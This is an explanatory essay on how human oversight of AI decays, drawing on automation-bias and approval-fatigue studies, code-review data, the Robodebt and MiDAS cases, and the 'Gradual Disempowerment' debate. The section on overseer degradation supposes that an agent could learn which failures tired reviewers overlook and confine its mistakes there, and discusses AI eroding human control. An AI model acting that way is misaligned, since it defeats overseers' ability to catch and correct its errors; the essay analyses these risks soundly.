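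Educators disagree about when students should start using AI. Turner's school uses AI exercises from the first year. Liu and his colleagues want students to show that they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool. Students would then practise finding and correcting its mistakes, and only later learn to work with it on real decisions. *Flight rules for clinical AI* similarly suggests restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) reports on guidance that students should think before they check AI.

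The two positions are closer than they look. Ke and colleagues cite research showing that guidance helps people who don't yet understand a subject and can hinder them once they do. That evidence suggests beginners need plenty of help, and a tutor can give it without doing a student's work if it asks for her diagnosis before commenting. Liu's restriction applies to the clinical tool that gives the answer, so a medical school could allow the tutor in the first year and withhold the clinical tool until the third.

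Employers have less reason than medical schools to make this distinction, since they also want the work done. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* outlines a new career path for call centres, in which beginners start by supervising and correcting AI, then move up through handling difficult calls and evaluating quality to managing operations. Beginners would practise on the AI's output instead of on customers' calls, so they would have to recognise bad answers before they had learned to handle calls themselves. A call centre could have them take some calls too, but it would then save less by using AI. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for such a path or will hire fewer juniors and hope to find experienced people elsewhere.

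## Why do human reviewers stop catching errors?

Reviewers can miss most errors without having lost any skill, even in their first week. They may trust the AI system too much, or see its answer before forming their own. They may also have too little time, grow tired of approving things, or have a manager who is more concerned about delays than mistakes.

### How many errors get through

Suppose a national benefits agency uses AI to make 100,000 decisions a year, and the AI gets 2% of them wrong. If reviewers catch 70% of those 2,000 errors, 600 get through, but if they catch only 30%, 1,400 do. The number of errors that get through is the number of decisions, times the AI's error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers miss.

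| AI error rate | Errors made | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 70% | 1,400 | 600 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 30% | 600 | 1,400 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |

Now suppose the supplier halves the error rate to 1%. Reviewers come across mistakes less often, check less carefully, and catch only 20% of them, down from 70%. The number of errors that get through rises from 600 to 800, even though the AI has improved. Reviewers would have to catch at least 40% to keep that number from rising.

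But if the reviewers had caught only 30% of errors before, the same change would cut the number of missed errors from 1,400 to 800. A better system therefore lets more errors through only where reviewers used to be good at catching them and then become much worse. An agency that doesn't know its detection rate can't tell whether the new system has increased or reduced the number of missed errors.

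Time limits what even a careful reviewer can do. If she handles 300 cases in an eight-hour day with no breaks, she has 96 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she could do only 24 a day. She might instead spend one minute on each of 290 cases, which leaves 19 minutes for each of the other ten. That works if she can tell within a minute which ten deserve the time, but at a 2% error rate about six of her 300 drafts are wrong, and those may read as well as the rest.

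### Trust and the pull of the first answer

Complacency makes some sense from the reviewer's side, because most of her checks only confirm that the machine was right. At a 2% error rate, she has to check 50 files on average to find one mistake, which takes almost 17 hours at 20 minutes a file. At a 1% error rate, it takes more than 33 hours.

A reviewer with automation bias looks at the case but follows the machine anyway. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most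 experienced, the figure fell from 82% to about 45%.

Part of that gap exists because correct suggestions help, so the gap overstates the harm from wrong ones. Still, the radiologists had no time to lose any skill during the experiment, and long experience only partly protected them.

Anchoring is a separate problem that depends on the order in which a person sees information. Someone who sees an answer first tends to stay close to it, whether it came from a machine or a colleague. Suppose a draft refuses disability support because the applicant can walk 200 metres. The caseworker searches the medical reports for walking distances, confirms the figure, and overlooks the page about epilepsy. If she had read the reports before the draft, she might have started with the epilepsy. She could still have deferred to the machine afterwards, but she would have formed her own view first.

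### Disagreeing often without catching the problem

Reviewers can also fail as a safeguard even when they often disagree with the system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2023, the researchers had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game that tested whether they would repay a loan. They used the results to train simple statistical models, not generative AI, to predict how well an applicant would perform.

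The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which applicant in each pair to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

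The warning made little difference. Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Choosing between two applicants at random would match the advice about half the time, so the professionals were hardly deferring to the AI. Their oversight still did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination, because they did not reject the biased advice in particular.

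German and Italian reviewers also had their own biases, tending to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, since reviewers could override it to suit their preferences. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

The result does not directly apply to a caseworker checking a misread report. Discrimination shows up in a pattern of choices, and a single pair of applicants may contain no wrong answer for a reviewer to spot. The professionals also had only a few euros at stake. But they were paid according to how well their chosen applicant performed and not for being fair, which was realistic and probably mattered.

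### Incentives to let errors pass

In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 of the participants, all volunteers, took part in this stage, but they described a problem of incentives rather than attention, in which a reviewer may notice an error and approve it anyway.

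Suppose the benefits agency requires a written justification for every override, and it takes ten minutes, long enough for the reviewer to close six more cases. Her manager sees the delay the same afternoon. If her override turns out to be wrong, she has held up a correct decision, and the record has her name on it. If she approves a faulty draft instead, nobody may find out until an appeal many months later, and by then she can blame the software. So she will object only when she is very sure, which is sensible for her but lets through the errors she merely suspects.

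This also limits what an agency can achieve by telling staff to be more vigilant. More vigilant reviewers would suspect more errors, but under these rules most suspicions are not worth the reviewer's ten minutes.

### Approval fatigue

A newer form of the problem comes from AI agents, which may stop many times during a task to ask permission to run a command or change a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

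Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. The high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe. And a user may reject a plan because she wants something different, not because she has found a mistake.

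Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because it used a planted error. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

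Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have arrived with the habit of clicking through such requests. They were also working in a test environment with no project of their own to protect, so developers at work might be more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages describe different people, and those who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner.

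Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. But its usage data suggest that many users find the requests a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission requests switched off.

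### More work than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how review changes when reviewers have more work than they can handle. The study followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before somebody merges them into the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

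The company's developers each wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review.

| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
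| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 a year later. If the shares apply to the same months, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, but reviewers as a group were still falling behind. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

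The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas one would expect it to rise if many more errors were getting through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat too, although it fell from 91% to 85%. They add that the merge rate reveals little about quality once review has become lenient or automated.

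The silent approvals may have innocent explanations. Automated reviewers may catch routine mistakes first, leaving people less to say, and human reviewers may save their comments for the changes that need them. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those written by AI drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. They were no less likely to receive a human review, which does not suggest that people approve AI's code without checking it.

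But nobody measured the detection rate at this company. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem with it, so a flat reversal rate could also mean that they had become worse at noticing problems. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The measures rule out a sudden drop in quality, but not a slow one. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on it, so other firms may see smaller changes.

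Studies of other software projects disagree about how closely people review AI's work. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those written by people, although developers merged the agents' work faster on average.

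*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. People reviewed the AI-written ones less often, typically by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all pull requests, including those without AI. Reviewers may be paying less attention to everything, or the changes may have grown longer without giving them more to comment on.

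### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

People who use agents a lot approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. New users interrupt the agent in 5% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work), compared with about 9% for the more experienced group.

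Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring. In its view, beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a news site, is less favourable, saying that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

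The figures don't show whether these users catch more errors. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An agent that runs without asking may also work for longer, which gives users more time to interrupt it. And people who reach 750 sessions are probably unlike those who gave up after ten, so the difference may not come from experience.

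Among agents that Anthropic's customers have built, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, people are least involved on the tasks where mistakes may be hardest to find afterwards.

### Does overseeing an agent wear down the overseer?

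Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in ways that outlast ordinary fatigue. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own. It takes Bainbridge's point that automation erodes the skills people need when it fails, and applies it to AI agents. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is correct and safe, and the agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than she can read them. She falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right if it passes its tests. With continued use, the paper argues, she loses both the skill and the alertness that oversight requires.

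Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make the AI worse. Developers often train and evaluate systems on how people respond to them. If a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it, the developer may count the approval as a success. Training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next user even less likely to check. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to overlook, and confine its mistakes to work that nobody inspects.

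At the city office, such feedback could be badly misleading. Its caseworkers receive 50 faulty drafts a month and correct ten. If the supplier treated every signed draft as a good one, it would train its system on the other 40 as if they were correct, teaching it to repeat their faults. It would also count the 30 correct drafts that caseworkers changed as failures.

Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI rather than oversee it. One study found less connectivity between brain regions when people wrote essays with an AI system, but this does not show that developers who supervise an agent become worse at supervising. Other evidence is developers' own accounts of boredom and lost concentration. Anthropic's experiment does measure oversight, but a drop within one session could disappear after a night's sleep. To show lasting damage, researchers would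 have to test the same overseers at intervals over months, when they were rested, and compare them with people who did the work themselves.

The evidence for the training loop is also indirect. Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" loop and cite research in which users preferred and trusted AI models that flattered them. That research supports one part of the loop, by showing that people's approval can reward the wrong behaviour, but it doesn't show that any agent has got worse because its overseers were tired. A developer could break the loop by independently checking whether a sample of the approved work was right, which is close to what the paper recommends.

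Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge the results of search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise while it works. This difference makes adaptation harder but not impossible. The experienced Claude Code users who stopped approving individual steps and interrupted more often may be an example of such adaptation.

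### Who takes the blame

Requiring human review may itself do harm if reviewers miss most errors for reasons they can't control. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argued that people are often unable to do what such policies ask of them, and that the policies then legitimise flawed systems. An agency that could not defend letting software alone refuse disability claims can defend the same software if a caseworker signs each refusal, whether or not she catches any errors.

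Human review also shifts blame onto the caseworker. When a wrong refusal is discovered, the agency can say that a trained employee approved it, and the supplier can say that its product only makes suggestions. But the caseworker had 96 seconds to review a draft that looked like all the others, and she didn't choose the software, the caseload or the rule that discouraged objections.

Green's argument doesn't show that agencies should remove the reviewer. Even reviewers who catch only 30% of errors stop 600 of them in 100,000 decisions, and without that review some people would have lost their income. Green objects to agencies relying on human review without evidence that it works, and he wanted them to produce that evidence before using the system.

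Of the 1,053 Anthropic testers who saw the dangerous command, 910 approved it, which shows why it is a mistake to treat missed errors as individual failings. If an agency's reviewers performed like that, disciplining the one whose mistake reached the newspapers would change very little, because most of the others would have made the same mistake.

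## What does the public lose when institutions stop using human judgement?

The public can lose staff who find errors, fit rules to unusual cases, answer for decisions, refuse unlawful orders and keep services running when systems fail. Staff do this work while deciding cases, so an institution that only counts decisions may not notice when the work stops.

A caseworker in the city office finds an error by phoning a doctor about two conflicting reports. She also fits rules to unusual cases. When an applicant can walk to the shops on most days but can't leave his bed on others, she has to work out what the rule about walking is for. If he asks why she refused him, she can explain, and her manager or a court can hold her to her reasons. Software can print reasons too, but nobody can discipline it for giving false ones.

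Staff rarely receive orders they should refuse. But if a mayor told an office of twelve caseworkers to reject applicants from a district that had voted against him, all twelve would have to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or go to a newspaper. If software makes the decisions, the mayor needs only the cooperation of the person who can change its settings.

Staff also keep the office open when the software fails. After a week without it, about 250 applicants would be waiting, and caseworkers who can still write a decision could at least help the most urgent ones. A manager who automates a team meets this year's budget target, but as the essay in Social Europe on what AI does well points out, nobody is accountable for whether the institution could still work without its AI system in five years.

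People often use their judgement badly. Reviewers miss errors, and officials may use their discretion to favour people like themselves or obey orders they should refuse. Official investigations of two benefit systems, in Australia and the US state of Michigan, give some idea of what staff contribute and where they fail. Both systems were largely rule-based, meaning the software applied rules that people had written.

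### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that claimed money back from people who had received welfare benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that heard 115 witnesses. Most of the following details come from her overview of the scheme, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

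Before Robodebt, the welfare department compared the earnings recipients reported to it with the earnings employers reported to the tax office. Each year, it selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department claimed a debt only after these checks.

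Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many as before. It told recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period of employment and calculated a debt from the result.

This averaging could produce debts that people did not owe. A woman might be unemployed and receive benefits for 13 fortnights, then earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the next 13. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year without saying when she started. The system divides the total by 26, which gives an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, even those when she had no job. She then appears to have received benefits she was not entitled to.

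Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so averages alone could not prove a debt. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services raised this problem in late 2014, and the department advised that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change.

Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government recovered more than A$750 million from over 380,000 people, and that people have blamed the scheme for contributing to several suicides. According to APRA (2024), Australia's regulator of banks and insurers, in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

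The unlawful rule was the main cause of the harm, because averages could not prove a debt whether a person or a computer did the calculation. Staff ran the first version of the scheme manually in 2015, and they also relied on tax data to claim debts from people who did not respond. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", though he notes that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. The 2015 version suggests that a human in the loop would not have been enough, because staff who had to apply the unlawful rule would still have raised unlawful debts.

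However, the rule is hard to separate from the removal of staff. Compliance officers used to obtain the pay records that showed what someone had earned in each fortnight. Without those officers, the department often had only an annual total, which it averaged to estimate fortnightly earnings. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and much of that saving depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online.

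Bad design made things worse. The department sent letters to the addresses it had on file, although some of the debts were years old and people had moved. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials could have predicted that the system would use averages for most people. Recipients also had to produce payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

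Removing staff also meant the rule could harm more people, because staff had reviewed only 20,000 files a year. At that rate, the department would have needed 43 years to review 866,857 discrepancies. It could have hired more officers, but they would have cost money, and the files that staff already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

### Why warnings did not stop it

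Some officials recognised the problem. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* lists several who objected before the scheme began, including one whose draft email said that neither policy nor legislation supported it. Someone later toned that email down. In early 2016, the compliance officer Colleen Taylor wrote to her supervisor and a staff help desk about debts based on averaged income. The Canberra Times reports that she retired in mid-2017 after her warnings that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people went unheeded.

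Taylor still had the skill needed for oversight, and she used it, but she lacked the authority to stop the scheme. Her departure did not stop it either, because the online system was designed to work with as few compliance officers as possible. A refusal has more force when an institution depends on the people who refuse. The old reviews could not have gone ahead if all the compliance officers had refused to work on them.

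Even so, Robodebt is poor evidence that officials reliably refuse unlawful orders. Holmes found that public servants went to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings, and that some acted dishonestly to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. The Ombudsman and the appeals tribunal did not stop it either. The failures were human as well as technical, and they reached the top of the institution.

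The Robodebt scheme continued long after its faults became public. It had attracted significant criticism by early 2017, according to The New Daily. According to figures in the Australian Government's response to the inquiry, there were 220,439 reviews before that point and 928,751 afterwards, so about four in five came after the criticism. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the benefits agency consult frontline staff when designing new programmes and give them a way to report problems. It also recommended that senior executives spend some time in frontline jobs, where they would meet the people their decisions affect.

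### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud and impose penalties. According to Bridge Michigan, it was designed to operate without human oversight. From October 2013 to August 2015, the system decided many cases on its own and passed others to an investigator. Michigan Public (2017) reports that people it wrongly accused lost wages and tax refunds, and that the state later dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

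The 93% error rate often cited in accounts of the scandal comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and covers only the cases the state had rechecked by then. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying numbers. The state had reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them.

The final review was larger, covering 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It allows a comparison between cases with and without staff involvement.

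| How the agency first decided | Cases | Share reversed on review | Findings reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

If the two groups of cases were alike, sending every case to investigators would have prevented about 16,500 of the 34,200 reversed findings in the first group. But the agency did not assign cases at random. It may have sent investigators the more suspicious cases, in which an accusation of fraud was more likely to be right. If so, the gap between 85% and 44% overstates how much the investigators helped.

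A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. In most reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. Comparing wages with benefits reveals an overpayment but usually not intent, so somebody has to ask the claimant what happened and judge the answer. MiDAS left out that step when it decided cases alone.

Investigators still made many accusations that the state later withdrew, mainly because of another averaging rule. The agency spread a person's wages for a three-month period evenly over the weeks and concluded that she had worked in weeks when she was claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. By May 2017, the agency had rechecked 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them, and averaging accounted for 72% of those reversals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency,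 *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

So of every 100 such cases, about 34 failed because of the averaging rule and about 13 for other reasons. The 34 may include some people who did work in those weeks, since the agency withdrew the accusation unless the employer could supply weekly records. In about seven of the other 13, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new, which investigators might have learned the first time if they had asked the right questions.

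As in Australia, staff could not make up for a bad rule. But the Michigan figures suggest more strongly that removing staff caused additional harm, because the state reversed a much larger share of the decisions that no person had seen than of the others.

Both governments bypassed staff who could still do the work, so neither case is evidence of deskilling. Michigan later relied on staff to recheck tens of thousands of cases. Australia's remedy required less judgement because it cancelled every debt that involved averaging. An agency whose employees had spent ten years signing the software's drafts might have been unable to work out which people the system had wrongly accused, even after switching it off.

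### Claims about newer systems

Critics say Australia is making similar mistakes again. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) claims that people can have the result of a new automated assessment reviewed, but that the reviewer can only order another assessment, which the system also decides. If that is right, the review is a formality because the reviewer lacks the authority, rather than the skill, to change the result. However, an opinion piece is much weaker evidence than an inquiry with 115 witnesses.

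A law article, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), also examines a flawed automated scheme from the years after Robodebt. One of its questions is how one person's successful review could lead an agency to correct a fault for everyone. Caseworkers can help because someone who has read 200 similar files may notice that the system makes the same mistake in all of them, while a person who appeals knows only that the decision in her own case was wrong.

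### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the concern about staff to whole societies. Their paper, published in January 2025, argues that governments and economies have served people partly because they could not function without them. Nobody planned this constraint, and AI could weaken it without anyone intending to. The argument has six steps:

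1. Governments, economies and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying to, because these systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
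5. Problems spread between systems. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can use the money to influence politics, for instance.
6. If enough systems stop serving people at once, humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence its future.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence gave rulers a reason to fund schools and extend the vote, because they needed educated workers for a modern economy and motivated soldiers for the army. They compare a future state that gets most of its income from taxes on AI companies to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, so a government that already answers to voters may continue to do so when its income changes.

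Even a dictator needs people to carry out his orders. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and they have reason to if their relatives might be in it. Officials can also interpret a harsh rule leniently. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this constraint, because a system that its owner fully controls does not object on grounds of conscience. They acknowledge the attractions, including less corruption, lower crime and more efficient services. An official who can refuse an unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one or ask for a bribe.

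Engineers might build AI systems that refuse unlawful instructions. That would preserve part of the constraint, as long as the government giving the orders could not remove the safeguard. In an office of twelve caseworkers, each person has their own conscience, which a mayor can't alter.

Robodebt is a small example of how the need for human labour can limit a government without anybody planning it. Compliance officers' limited time, rather than any law, capped the number of debt reviews. Software removed that cap for an unlawful scheme, and it could also remove it for a good one, such as finding hundreds of thousands of people who are entitled to benefits they have never claimed.

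### Why competition matters

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would push institutions to replace people even if no AI system sought power and each did exactly what its users asked. A bank whose staff check every AI decision has higher costs and works more slowly than a rival without such checks. It may lose customers even if its managers believe in the checks, and then the banks that survive are those with fewer checks. Governments face similar pressure from other governments, above all in military matters.

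Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, even before it can. Fewer people then learn to do the work, which helps bring about the change they expected.

The city office has no competitor, so this pressure applies to it less directly, but it still has a budget. Social Europe reports that in a UK government trial, an AI assistant saved each of 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day. A finance department could let caseworkers use that time to phone doctors, or it could employ fewer caseworkers.

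Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy institution tries to correct a failing one, it can move the problem somewhere else. If AI took most jobs and the state supported everyone from taxes on AI companies, people would not starve. But this support would weaken them politically, because they would depend on the state for income while the state would no longer depend on them for tax revenue.

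### A sociological objection

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this argument and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. He accepts that such gradual scenarios improve on stories of a sudden AI takeover, because they consider the economy, culture and politics. But he thinks they are still technologically deterministic, meaning they treat technology as the cause of events and people as onlookers. He also objects that all the feedback in these scenarios makes matters worse. In real societies, people notice a change and react, which can slow or reverse it.

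Jedlička describes several ways this could happen. People act on what they believe AI will do, whether or not they are right, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. They also organise, as the Luddites did when these English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they won attention with a strike over AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the Luddites did. Others will depend on AI for their living and defend it, so he expects conflict between the two groups.

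He also doubts that events would follow the same course everywhere. The European Union has stronger worker protection than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies. Early choices can be hard to reverse, as when Britain set its railway gauge by law in 1846, so countries that start differently may stay different. This counts against the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

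People's feelings about AI could also divide them. Those who grow attached to AI companions may campaign on the companions' behalf. Others may resent AI systems that tell them what to do and resist to regain their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes so fast that it transforms the world. What Jedlička calls a "social singularity" would occur earlier, when people's expectation of this change makes them react strongly enough to redirect AI development. A warning about disempowerment could then prevent the predicted outcome by persuading people to resist.

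He concedes that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading, and that the Luddites had little lasting direct effect. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for years before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power. He uses historical cases as illustrations, without claiming that history will repeat itself. His argument makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it does not show that people would win.

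*Gradual Disempowerment* already partly answers this. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and a protest can work because a government needs the protesters' cooperation or fears that the police will side with them. Jedlička's examples come from times when people had that leverage, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will reduce it. They also expect governments with advanced surveillance to predict and suppress protests.

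Jedlička could respond well with his point about timing, that people who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it while they still have it. The dispute then depends on whether enough of them will recognise the danger in time, which neither paper can settle by argument. Deskilling could shorten the time they have. Voters might demand that the city office stop using AI, but if nobody there can decide a case without it, the office could comply only by closing until it had trained new staff.

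### Worse institutions or a permanent loss of influence?

The modest version of the argument about institutions is that those that replace staff may make worse decisions and take longer to correct them, while the extreme version is that humanity permanently loses its influence over the future. Robodebt and MiDAS fit the modest version, although bad rules caused much of the harm in both. People also regained control in both cases. The schemes ended, and courts and official reviews helped to undo some of the damage.

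According to Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they can take the decisions back. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment therefore has to show, with separate evidence for each step, that institutions will transfer important authority to AI, that people will lose real influence as a result, and that they will then have no realistic way to restore it.

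Lost skill matters mainly for the last step. Within one institution, it can make returning to human decisions slow and expensive, as it did at the accounting firm AccComp. But AccComp could relearn the work from people elsewhere. The extreme version would require the skill to disappear almost everywhere, including among retired experts, in universities and in countries that had adopted AI more slowly.

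Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome between the two, which they call relative disempowerment. People remain rich and well cared for, but AI systems make most of the decisions that matter. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. This would be hard to recognise, because economic growth and living standards could both be rising, and oversight boards could still exist even though they might be unable to follow what the systems were doing.

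### When many institutions make the same mistake

If many institutions use the same few AI models, they may fail in the same way at the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki briefly mention this risk of correlated failure as one reason a local error could have wider effects.

Suppose ten cities use AI to assess disability claims, and each city's system has a 5% chance of misreading reports on a particular rare disease. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all ten get it wrong is about one in ten trillion. If all ten cities use the same model in the same way, the chance is 5%. The expected number of cities that get it wrong is 0.5 in both cases, so sharing a model does not cause more mistakes on average.

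Mistakes are harder to discover when institutions all use the same model. If one city refuses patients whom nine others accept, a patients' group can point to the difference, but if all ten refuse them, the refusals look normal. An appeal may not help either. If the doctor used the model to write her report, the office used it to decide, and the tribunal uses it to summarise the file, the three assessments may not be independent.

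Caseworkers who can judge a claim without the model provide an independent opinion. If ten offices use the same model, one office with such caseworkers could be enough to expose a mistake in the other nine. If the staff of all ten have lost the skill, the mistake may last until somebody outside notices it. If the model is unavailable for a week, an office that can't work without it can ask its neighbours for help, unless they have stopped working too.

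Sharing a model also has an advantage, because the supplier can correct a fault for all ten cities at once. And institutions can make the same mistake without sharing any technology. Australia averaged annual earnings across fortnights, Michigan averaged quarterly wages across weeks, and both used these averages to accuse people of taking money they weren't entitled to.

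## Which signs show that skill or oversight is being lost?

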